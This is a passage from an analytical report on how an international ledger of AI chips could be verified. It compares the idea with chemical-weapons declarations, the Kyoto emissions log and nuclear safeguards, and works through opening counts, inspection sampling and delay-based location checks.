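These disagreements are larger than a few kilograms lost to spills. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, describes two kinds of discrepancy. In one, a country declares an export above the threshold and the other country declares no import. In the other, both countries declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. According to the center, 581 of 817 transfers in 2019, or 71 percent, had discrepancies.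 The rate was nearly the same four years later.

Most of the causes of discrepancies that the OPCW lists are mundane. Someone enters litres or tonnes instead of kilograms. A declaration of "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred in some countries and one and a half in others. A cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two countries declare it in different years and their figures don't match in either. An exporter names a country that the cargo only passed through, or a government doesn't know what has entered its own free port. Some declarations are missing. Of the 102 states that submitted annual declarations in 2024, 76 met the deadline.

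A chip ledger would avoid several of these problems. For example, nobody would have to work out how much of a mixture is the controlled substance. Matching each shipment by identifier, instead of comparing yearly totals, would also prevent discrepancies from cargoes that leave in December and arrive in January, because the ledger would list those chips as in transit at the end of the year.

Reporting thresholds could cause as much trouble for chips as they do for chemicals. In one of the OPCW's examples, two countries both require a company to report only when its own trade reaches the convention's threshold. The exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes, because its smaller traders did not have to report. The importing country declares 2.6 tonnes. The declarations differ by 1.4 tonnes even though every company followed its national rules.

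The same thing would happen if chip sellers had to report only orders of more than 16 chips. A company could place ten orders of ten chips each and truthfully report 100 chips that no seller had declared. So sellers would have to report every sale, however small, if the buyer files stock reports.

The OPCW also tolerates differences below its thresholds. In another of its examples, one country declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other declares importing 20. The exporter checks its records and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy. Such a tolerance saves staff time when the measurements are rough. In a chip ledger, a diverter would know from a published tolerance exactly how many chips they could take without creating a discrepancy.

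Records for Schedule 1 chemicals agree far better. Seventeen states declared 29 transfers for 2023. In 28 cases, both the sender and the receiver had notified the OPCW of the transfer and declared it, and in the other, only the receiver had. This is some evidence for using notices of individual transfers rather than yearly totals, though the sample is small and governments presumably take more care with these chemicals.

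The high error rate for the other chemicals matters even if every error is innocent. An official with 567 discrepancies to resolve cannot easily tell which one, if any, conceals a diversion. A chip authority would have the same problem if most of its alarms came from bad paperwork.

### How well the Kyoto log worked

The International Transaction Log had a much cleaner record, but it operated in much easier conditions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, industrialised countries received tradable emission allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Each country kept its allowances in a national registry, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) ran the central log that connected the registries.

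The Kyoto Protocol's international transaction log checked each transaction a registry proposed against the treaty's rules, in real time and before it took effect (UNFCCC, *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol*, 2025). If the transaction broke a rule, the registry had to terminate it. When a European Union registry was involved, the log also sent the details to a separate EU log, which applied the EU's additional rules. A chip treaty could similarly divide the work between an international ledger and stricter national ones.

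The log also reconciled stocks by comparing each registry's holdings with the log's own record of them. The UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, when 38 national registries and one registry for credits from projects in developing countries were connected. No reconciliation that year revealed an inconsistency. The log was designed to cancel any transaction that hadn't finished within 24 hours, but it never had to, and the average transaction took 1.1 seconds.

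This was an easy test, because only four transactions moved units between registries that year. National registries had been unable to trade with each other since September 2023. They and the project registry also carried out 5,031 cancellations of project credits, which take units out of circulation, but a cancellation doesn't require a second registry to agree.

Kyoto units are also easier to account for than chips because a unit exists only as an entry in a registry. Once the registry and the log agree, there is no physical stock to inspect. An equally reliable chip log could make everyone's records match, but someone would still have to check that the chips were physically present.

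Checking transfers in advance has advantages over the OPCW's practice of comparing declarations afterwards. A seller could propose a transfer to the ledger, which would change the owner's name only after confirming that the seller was the recorded holder and that nobody had reported the chips lost or destroyed. This would catch a mistyped identifier, or an attempt to sell the same chip twice, before it was recorded. It could not stop someone from shipping chips without approval, but those chips would still be registered to someone other than the buyer, and any honest repair shop that received one would notice.

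The drawback is that trade comes to depend on the log. With little left for the Kyoto log to do, the UNFCCC scheduled its closure for 31 March 2026 and warned that a disconnected registry would generally be unable to complete even a cancellation unless it was reprogrammed, because its software would still require an approval that could no longer arrive. If a chip ledger had to approve every sale, a technical failure or an unpaid budget could halt legal trade. The Kyoto log was down for about 59 hours a year, including planned maintenance (99.33 percent availability). Even with so few transactions, running it cost €2.2 million between January 2024 and August 2025.

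### Lies on which both parties agree

Matching can't expose a sale that both companies leave out, but at least one of them may then have trouble balancing its books.

Suppose a dealer receives 10,000 chips and reports selling 9,000. It secretly sells another 40 to a buyer who doesn't report the purchase either. The dealer's and buyer's reports agree, but the dealer's books show 1,000 chips in stock when it has only 960.

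The dealer could claim to have destroyed the 40 chips, but would need a recycler or witness to back up the claim. It could ask its supplier to report delivering 9,960, but then the supplier's books would be off by 40. The main benefit of connecting every custodian's balance to the next one's is that either lie requires another accomplice, who may also have a gap to explain.

The dealer's easiest option is to report a false count of 1,000, which makes the books balance. This is possible because custodians count their own stock, as nuclear operators do, so the physical inventory in the equation is initially only a claim by the company being examined.

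A buyer can also hide chips without an accomplice. For example, it could receive 1,000 chips, confirm the delivery, then move 200 to an undeclared site and still report 1,000 at every stocktaking. The seller's report and the receipt would both be true, and because only the buyer reports its stock, no other report would contradict the false figure. Smuggling through a front company could look much like this. A record of chip use might help, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends that inspection results should match data centres' usage reports. But a company that falsifies its stock figure can also falsify its usage reports, so someone has to physically inspect the chips.

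The IAEA acknowledges the same limit when it compares nuclear accounts with a bank's. Good accounts show that money is missing, no matter who took it or how, but only if nobody has tampered with the accounts. Banks therefore have external auditors as well as internal ones. In the IAEA's comparison, the state authority is the internal auditor and the IAEA is the external one.

The choice of auditor is especially important for a treaty. A company that lies to its own government risks being contradicted by reports from its suppliers, carriers and customs officers. A government that wants to cheat can tell all of them what to write and instruct its national authority to approve the result. Its reports might then agree perfectly from delivery to destruction. If the chips were imported, the foreign factory's and exporter's own records could still contradict those reports. If the government's own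 factories made the chips, it could leave a batch out of every record, and reconciliation would not detect the omission.

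## How would the opening count be established?

Chips that a government leaves out of every record would be hardest to find if it already had them when the ledger began. The opening count would have to include every AI chip sold in earlier years, even though nobody reported those sales to the ledger.

### Why an opening error lasts

Suppose a cloud company owns 10,500 chips on the first day and declares 10,000. During the year it receives 2,000 and ships 1,000, so the balance equation gives a book inventory of 11,000. At the stocktaking the company has 11,500 chips, but it leaves out the same 500 and reports 11,000. The unexplained difference is zero, and it will be zero every year that the company leaves those chips out.

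Hiding 500 newly bought chips would be riskier, because their seller would have reported the delivery. The ledger has no seller's report for chips bought before it began, unless the authority goes back and collects one.

Honest mistakes are easier to fix. If staff had forgotten 500 chips in a warehouse, the next full count would show a surplus and the company could correct its opening figure. The authority should ask for the original invoice, though, since a company could use such corrections to add smuggled chips to its ledger.

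The longer governments wait to start the ledger, the more existing chips the opening count must cover. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an opening error of 5 percent would hide more than three times as much computing power if the ledger started a year later. Barnett writes that governments expecting restrictions might also stockpile chips beforehand. The authority would therefore want sales records from well before anyone announced the ledger.

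### How a census would work

A census would start with the makers, because they know how many chips they produced and who first bought them. Suppose a maker's records show a million chips of one model. Custodians declare 900,000, and owners can document the destruction of another 30,000. The remaining 70,000 may be in use, in storage or in a landfill. The authority should keep their entries open, as it would for lost chips.

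Makers' records overstate the number of surviving chips because they include chips that owners have since scrapped. Custodians' declarations understate it because some owners forget or lie. The true figure should lie between the two if the makers' records are complete.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, start-ups and server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. The server builders' records matter because these companies assemble or sell most servers containing Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's invoices may not name the final user. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government projects will have bought chips through a traceable channel at some point. That is plausible for a country that imports its chips, but less so for one that makes them. Foreign inspectors would see only samples of the sales data.

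Buyers' invoices and asset registers would provide a second version of the same sales, and custodians' declarations a third.

Some owners will not want to come forward, so Scher and colleagues suggest paying them. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep ownership if they moved the chips to a monitored site, perhaps by offering cheap electricity there. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repaired them. Holders of smuggled chips would probably need an amnesty, since coming forward would otherwise mean confessing to a crime. At $25,000 each, buying back 100,000 chips would cost $2.5 billion.

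Inspectors would visit the largest sites first. Under the draft's timetable, authorities would have to find clusters of each size by these deadlines:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline | Time a cluster this size needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---:|---|---:|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The deadlines roughly match how long each cluster would need to reach the treaty's absolute limit on training. The deadline for a cluster of 16 chips can be two years because no one could do much harm with it sooner. The first deadline is feasible only if governments have been tracking large clusters before the treaty takes effect, which Scher and colleagues assume. Inspectors would go to major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

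Scher and colleagues expect this order to capture most chips quickly, because relatively few facilities hold the vast majority. The largest sites alone would not be enough, however. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that just over 60 very large sites account for about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power, a rough figure because the list includes sites under construction. Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A census could therefore move fastest by collecting those companies' asset records and then sending inspectors to check them.

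### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the best public substitute for a census. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about half of them that year. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 16 million were operating, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to use. If so, inspectors who counted only running chips would miss about a fifth of the stock.

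*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's finding that the total grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace, the 20 million would have grown to roughly 32 million by mid-2026.

For individual makers, the table combines Epoch's estimates of stock with quarterly shipments from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses the same unit:

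| Maker | Shipped in the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Estimated stock | Uncertainty |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips shipped outside China by October 2025 | Nvidia's own figures are 4 million and 3 million |
| Google | 976,000 | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| AMD | 226,000 | Not available | AMD doesn't regularly publish its AI chip revenue |
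| Amazon | 221,000 | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, or about 930,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 percent |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 710,000 H100-equivalents shipped in 2024 and 2025 | 130,000 to 240,000 for 2024; 450,000 to 620,000 for 2025 |

Hopper is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor. Trainium2 is Amazon's AI chip, and TPUs are Google's AI chips.

Google also owns the most chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. The other four large American owners are Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Everyone else owns almost a quarter of the total, nearly 5 million H100-equivalents.

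Converting all chips to a single unit hides differences between them. According to the iXBT article, Blackwell chips accounted for 50 percent of the world's peak speed in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its estimated capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory. A ledger should therefore record each chip's model and leave the conversion until later.

### How Epoch derives its figures

Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's AI hardware revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. The resulting count depends heavily on that price. Epoch estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from Hopper chips outside China, which would mean 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

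Totals given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch's estimate. He claimed 6 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, but he counted the two dies in each package separately, so Epoch halves his figure to 3 million. Its own estimate is still about 15 percent lower.

Epoch's estimate for Amazon was less accurate. In January 2026 it used satellite images of data centres, company statements and analysts' reports to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Nvidia's and Amazon's disclosures are only company statements, but they show how much a duty to report could improve on outside estimates.

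Epoch AI also infers ownership from spending. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers. Epoch divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales for 2025 from 11 to about 13 percent, because the lower figure would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

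Epoch AI estimates production from sales by assuming that the factory finished the silicon about ten weeks before each sale and that packaging began about eight weeks before. It then adds chips that makers had produced but not yet sold. Nvidia valued its finished, unsold goods at $8.8 billion in January 2026, and Epoch attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips. If the AI chips were all B200s, a Blackwell model that costs about $6,400 to make, there would be about a million of them. The opening balance would have to include these chips, although no sales record lists them.

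Finally, Epoch works out how many silicon wafers and how much packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory these chips would have needed, and compares the results with the estimated world supply. This could reveal that an estimate was too high, because supply limits how many chips can be made. This check isn't an independent count of production, since the chip numbers come from the sales estimates.

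An authority with factory records could do the calculation in the other direction, multiplying the number of finished wafers by the usable dies on each to get the number of dies that should exist. Outsiders can't do this accurately. Epoch's estimates of TSMC's output of 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter.

### What a 5 percent error would hide

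A 5 percent error in a count of 20 million H100-equivalents would be a million H100-equivalents. That is enough to hide ten clusters of 100,000 H100s, the upper end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. It is also enough to hide two campuses the size of Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic. Epoch estimates that this campus had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in December 2025, equivalent to 476,000 H100s at about 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100.

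The actual uncertainty is larger. Most of Epoch's 90 percent intervals for individual estimates run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. Some errors cancel when Epoch adds the estimates together, but a mistaken assumption about Nvidia's prices would affect much of the total. A census based on makers' own unit records should be far more accurate, except where those records are missing or out of date.

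### Where the count is weakest

Retired and resold chips are a problem even if every maker cooperates. Epoch doesn't subtract scrapped chips, because recent sales are so large that old ones hardly affect total computing power, but an authority trying to locate each chip can't ignore them. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in 2020, and a typical chip lasts between three and six years, so many A100s may be scrap by now. Nobody had to report destroying or reselling them. An owner who secretly kept 1,000 of them could claim to have thrown them away years ago, and the authority would have little evidence to disprove it.

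Private holdings are poorly known as well. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the quarter of the world's computing power held outside China and the five big American companies. It can estimate the holdings of a few companies, such as xAI, but the rest is spread among smaller cloud companies, other businesses, universities and governments. Some of the chips may be in military data centres.

Epoch also leaves out several makers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and various start-ups, whose chips it thinks probably make up less than 10 percent of world computing power. A gap of that size is acceptable in a study of industry trends, but in an opening count, even a 5 percent error would hide two sites the size of New Carlisle.

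Epoch's count excludes gaming cards. Nvidia earns close to 90 percent of its revenue from data centres, but gaming cards are cheaper, so their share of units is probably larger than their share of revenue. If an agreement exempted them, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests it could, the opening balance would cover only data-centre chips, and the authority should describe it that way.

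### Chips made in China

Estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Epoch's best estimate is about 800,000, close to SemiAnalysis's. The investment firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Epoch suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei relied on dies from TSMC until the US tightened its export controls, so foreign records should exist for part of its stock. An authority would have only Chinese records for the dies that Chinese factories made.

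Even published production figures can be hard to interpret without an opening balance. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported making 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. Its stated growth rates imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 and sold about 38,900. Epoch assumes that the extra 13,900 were small chips for other devices. The company may also have sold stock from earlier years, and its opening inventory for 2024 would help show whether it did.

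*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China as a whole has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what Epoch's ownership share implies. The estimates differ in scope because ChinaTalk's includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. A ledger would record the remotely used chips in the countries where they are located. ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by counting supply and by estimating how much computing Chinese AI models need, but it considers the result reliable only to within a factor of ten.

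### North Korea's declaration

Nuclear inspectors have twice had to check an opening balance that a state had good reason to falsify. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its initial report to the IAEA that May, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors in North Korea took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant to collect traces. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so inspectors could use the amount present to work out when the plutonium was last separated. The samples suggested that reprocessing had taken place several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste also didn't match, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium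 than it had declared.

American satellite images then showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste. The IAEA demanded access in February 1993, and North Korea refused. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. Inspectors could show that the declaration was wrong, but never established how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence agencies thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

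Chips have no counterpart to the americium. Swabbing an empty server rack won't reveal how many chips it held or when they left. The closest substitute would be a stray chip whose ECID belonged to a production batch missing from the maker's declaration. One such chip could disprove the declaration, but only if an inspector came across it. Satellite images have a more direct counterpart, since large data centres are visible from above. The unloading of the reactor also has a counterpart, because an owner could scrap old servers and delete their logs just before a census.

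### South Africa's declaration

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and submitted its initial report that October. It had made highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, at a pilot plant outside Pretoria from the late 1970s until 1990. Inspectors had to find out whether the country had declared all of this uranium. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining the treaty.

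The plant had not run continuously, and a breakdown in 1979 had stopped it for months, so its maximum capacity was a poor guide to its output. Inspectors used its operating records to reconstruct what it could have produced. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small enriched portion and a large depleted one, and all the uranium-235 that enters must end up in the product, the depleted material or the waste. At first the figures for uranium-235 going in and coming out didn't match. After more work on the records, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration.

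A similar method could work well for chips. Factories record the wafers they process and the dies that pass testing, and packaging plants and memory suppliers keep their own records. From these records, an authority could work out how many chips a factory should have produced and compare that with what its owner declared.

The weak point is the reported share of failed dies, because a factory could report good dies as faulty and sell them secretly. South Africa still had its depleted uranium, which inspectors could measure, but a chip factory may have discarded its rejected dies long ago. The records would also show only what the factory made, not where the chips went. Most of South Africa's enriched uranium had stayed with a few state bodies, while chips have passed through thousands of private owners.

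South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted inspectors to believe it, so it gave them wide access to sites and staff. It had destroyed many documents about weapon design but kept the production records. Most chip companies have no duty to keep factory and sales records for a future census. Governments could impose that duty well before they agree on a ledger.

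## How could false entries about declared chips be caught?

After the opening count, inspectors can compare its entries with the chips. An entry is false if the chip is gone, has been replaced by a different one, or exists but is not at its recorded location. Inspecting every chip in a ledger of millions would cost too much, so an authority would have to inspect a sample in person and rely on cheaper remote checks for the rest.

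### How many items to check

Suppose a custodian declares *N* servers and *d* of the entries are false. Inspectors examine *n* servers chosen at random. They need *n* to be large enough that the probability of missing every false entry is at most β, a small value they are willing to accept.

The exact chance of missing every false server is the product of *d* probabilities, one for each false server. Inspectors miss the first if it isn't among the *n* servers they chose, which has a probability of 1 − n/N. The chosen servers must then all be among the other N − 1, so the probability of also missing the second is 1 − n/(N − 1). This continues to the last false server, for which the probability is 1 − n/(N − d + 1).

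The denominators run from N down to N − d + 1, and their average is N − (d − 1)/2. Using that average in every term gives a close approximation:

*β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (d − 1)/2))^d*

Taking the d-th root of both sides and solving for *n* gives the sampling rule:

*n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)*

With 10,000 declared servers and a 5 percent chance of missing every false one, the rule gives:

| False servers | Servers to check |
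|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Inspectors can detect a large fraud with few checks, but a small one takes very many. The size of the fleet hardly matters if the share of false entries stays the same. With 1,000 false entries among 100,000 servers, inspectors would need 298 checks, only four more than with 100 false entries among 10,000 servers.

In 2023 CNAS used a slightly simpler formula, which assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip twice. It calculated that inspectors would need 229 checks to be 90 percent sure of detecting 10,000 smuggled chips in a stock of a million. The rule above gives almost the same figure. The results differ when inspectors check a large share of the stock. For ten false servers in 10,000, they would need about 2,990 checks under the CNAS formula instead of 2,590.

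CNAS wanted to detect large-scale smuggling within any six-month period, so it proposed 229 checks every six months, or about 460 a year. These checks would rarely detect smaller losses. If 100 of the million chips were missing, a year of checks would have less than a 5 percent chance of picking any of them. Inspectors would need about 72,000 checks to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one of 40 missing H100s, a loss that would break the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Random sampling therefore suits an export-control office much better than a treaty with a limit of 16 chips.

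Shavit's inspectors would sample chips for traces of forbidden training, so they need to find chips that took part in the run. If a developer used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, 29 checks would probably be enough to find one, provided each of those 1,000 had kept a readable trace.

Inspectors can also spread their checks over time. If the entries for the same ten of 10,000 servers stayed false all year and inspectors checked a new random sample of 250 servers each month, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. This would take 3,000 checks, somewhat more than a single large inspection would need, but inspectors would catch a large fraud within the first month or two.

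Checking every server at a few sites saves travel, but it can miss false entries concentrated at one site. Suppose the 10,000 servers are spread evenly over 50 sites, and all 100 false entries are at one of them. Inspectors who pick five sites at random and check all 1,000 servers there have only a 10 percent chance of visiting the right one. Checking 294 servers chosen at random from the whole list would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, but they would have to visit nearly every site to check about six servers at each.

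### Random choice and short notice

The calculation assumes that the custodian can't predict or influence which servers the inspectors will examine. The custodian should therefore submit its list before the authority draws the sample, along with a cryptographic commitment so that neither side can later change the list. If the custodian says a chosen server is away for repair, the inspectors should record it as unverified and go to the repair shop to check it. They shouldn't accept a substitute, because the custodian could then swap out any server it didn't want inspected.

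Short notice matters because a sample includes very few chips. CNAS suggested that owners could mail the chosen chips to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world, where staff would read the identifiers, look for tampering and check the package receipts. If 10,000 of a million chips were in China, a random sample of 229 would include only two or three of them. A smuggling network that could bring back two or three chips every six months would pass. The plan therefore depends on a deadline too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China, even in a suitcase.

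A custodian who knows the date of an on-site inspection could hide a shortfall by borrowing chips from another company or bringing them from a second warehouse. It would help to inspect several sites on the same day and freeze transfers between them until the inspectors finish.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill's House committee text would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way of securing exported chips. The text would not require these checks to be a surprise. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice because companies could otherwise move incriminating items before auditors arrive. The Commerce Department could still require surprise inspections, since the wording would permit them.

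### Reading the chip instead of the label

The sampling rule also assumes that inspectors recognise every false server they examine. If they recognise only half, they need to examine about twice as many servers, or 587 instead of 294 in the example with 100 false servers. If they can't tell false servers from real ones at all, a larger sample won't help.

A criminal case in New York shows why catching false entries matters. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The charges appear in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which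 they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. They also allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's own compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025. According to the Department of Justice, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers because the real ones had already gone to China. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared at a warehouse for a later Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, then attached them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the work. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether it succeeded.

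The paperwork was allegedly false too. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the Commerce inspection to December 2025. It says Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying. When the compliance team put shipments on hold, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds.

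A guilty plea supports only part of this account. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant. Sun's plea doesn't prove the charges against the other two, and no trial has tested the indictment's account of the audits.

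If that account is right, the auditors needed a check that a replica would fail, not a larger sample. Even if only half the servers in the warehouse had been fake, five random checks would have had a 97 percent chance of including one. Counting boxes and comparing stickers wouldn't expose a replica with the right sticker. But a box with no working chip inside can't return an ECID or sign a random number, so an inspector could carry a few servers to a powered bench and test the chips directly.

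Other records could have raised suspicion earlier. A buyer of $2.5 billion worth of servers normally wants to use them, so a large stock that stays in boxes needs an explanation. An authority could ask a landlord to confirm a lease and compare a site's electricity use with the number of chips supposedly running there. It should also choose the auditor itself, because a custodian or salesperson could pick a friendly one.

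### Whether the counts get done

Even a well-designed inventory can fall behind. The United States requires staff to check the serial numbers of certain sensitive weapons it gives to other countries, such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories in Ukraine were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of weapons under this monitoring, or 59 percent. The inspector general pointed to a shortage of staff and wartime limits on their movement.

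Because inventories were overdue, the records could not have revealed a theft promptly. That doesn't mean anyone stole the weapons, and the inspector general did not try to find out whether anyone had. Data centres are much easier to inspect than units at the front, but an authority with too few inspectors would build up a similar backlog.

CNAS reports that the US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), carried out only about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 for all kinds of goods, nine-tenths of them after shipment. Visiting each of the 460 sampled chips separately would use up nearly half of that capacity. The main advantage of posting chips to an office is that it avoids these visits. CNAS expected each check of a posted chip to take staff less than ten minutes, and to cause little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. It estimated that about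 5 percent of A100s in heavy use might fail each year, a hundred times the share that inspectors would ask to see.

CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000. Most of the money would pay for staff and offices, so running more checks would cut the average cost from about $22,000 a check to $2,400. CNAS also suggested checking trusted cloud companies less often. This would save money but make those companies more attractive places to hide false entries, so their chance of inspection should never fall to zero.

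### Measuring distance by delay

The authority can remotely check chips that are running and connected to a network. It places landmark servers, computers whose locations it knows and trusts, around the world. A landmark sends a chip a random number to sign and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal has to go there and back, so the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

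*Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If a landmark in Singapore receives a correct reply after 4 milliseconds, and the chip's key has stayed inside the chip, then the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in the Chinese island province of Hainan, roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

The same reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 600 kilometres, so the chip could be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Replies to landmarks in other cities would each give another circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and seldom take a straight route, so the chip is probably closer than the limit. The authority should still calculate with the full speed of light, because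 a cheat might have a faster connection than ordinary customers.

This method can show that a chip is near a landmark but can never show that it is far away, because congestion can also slow a reply. A chip in Singapore on a congested network might take 15 milliseconds to reply, which would allow a distance of 2,250 kilometres and no longer rule out Hainan. The landmark can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

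The check is harder near a border. If a data centre is 50 kilometres from one, even a landmark right beside it would need a reply within a third of a millisecond to show that the chip was not across the border, and the chip's own processing might take longer than that. The authority could measure the normal processing time and subtract it, but it would then have to trust that nobody had found a way to make the chip answer faster.

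If a cheat used a relay in Singapore to forward each random number to a chip in China, the reply would be late because the signal would still have to travel to China and back. To answer in time, the relay would need the chip's private key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates delay checks as harder to fool than GPS or radio tags, although it notes that dedicated spoofing equipment remains a theoretical concern.

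Chips that are switched off or in boxes can't respond to delay checks. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in warehouses. Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage, so a lack of response would have looked normal. A ledger could include a deadline for each chip's first response, and an inspector could visit if the chip missed it.

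A chip can also go silent for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown. At CNAS's failure rate of 5 percent a year, about 50,000 of a million chips would break annually. An owner could hide 1,000 diverted chips among them unless the authority examined at least a random sample of the chips reported broken.

Even a perfect location check would not identify the operator or show what the chip was computing.

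### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a working system of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to report on their Nvidia chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The software lets neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after shipment.

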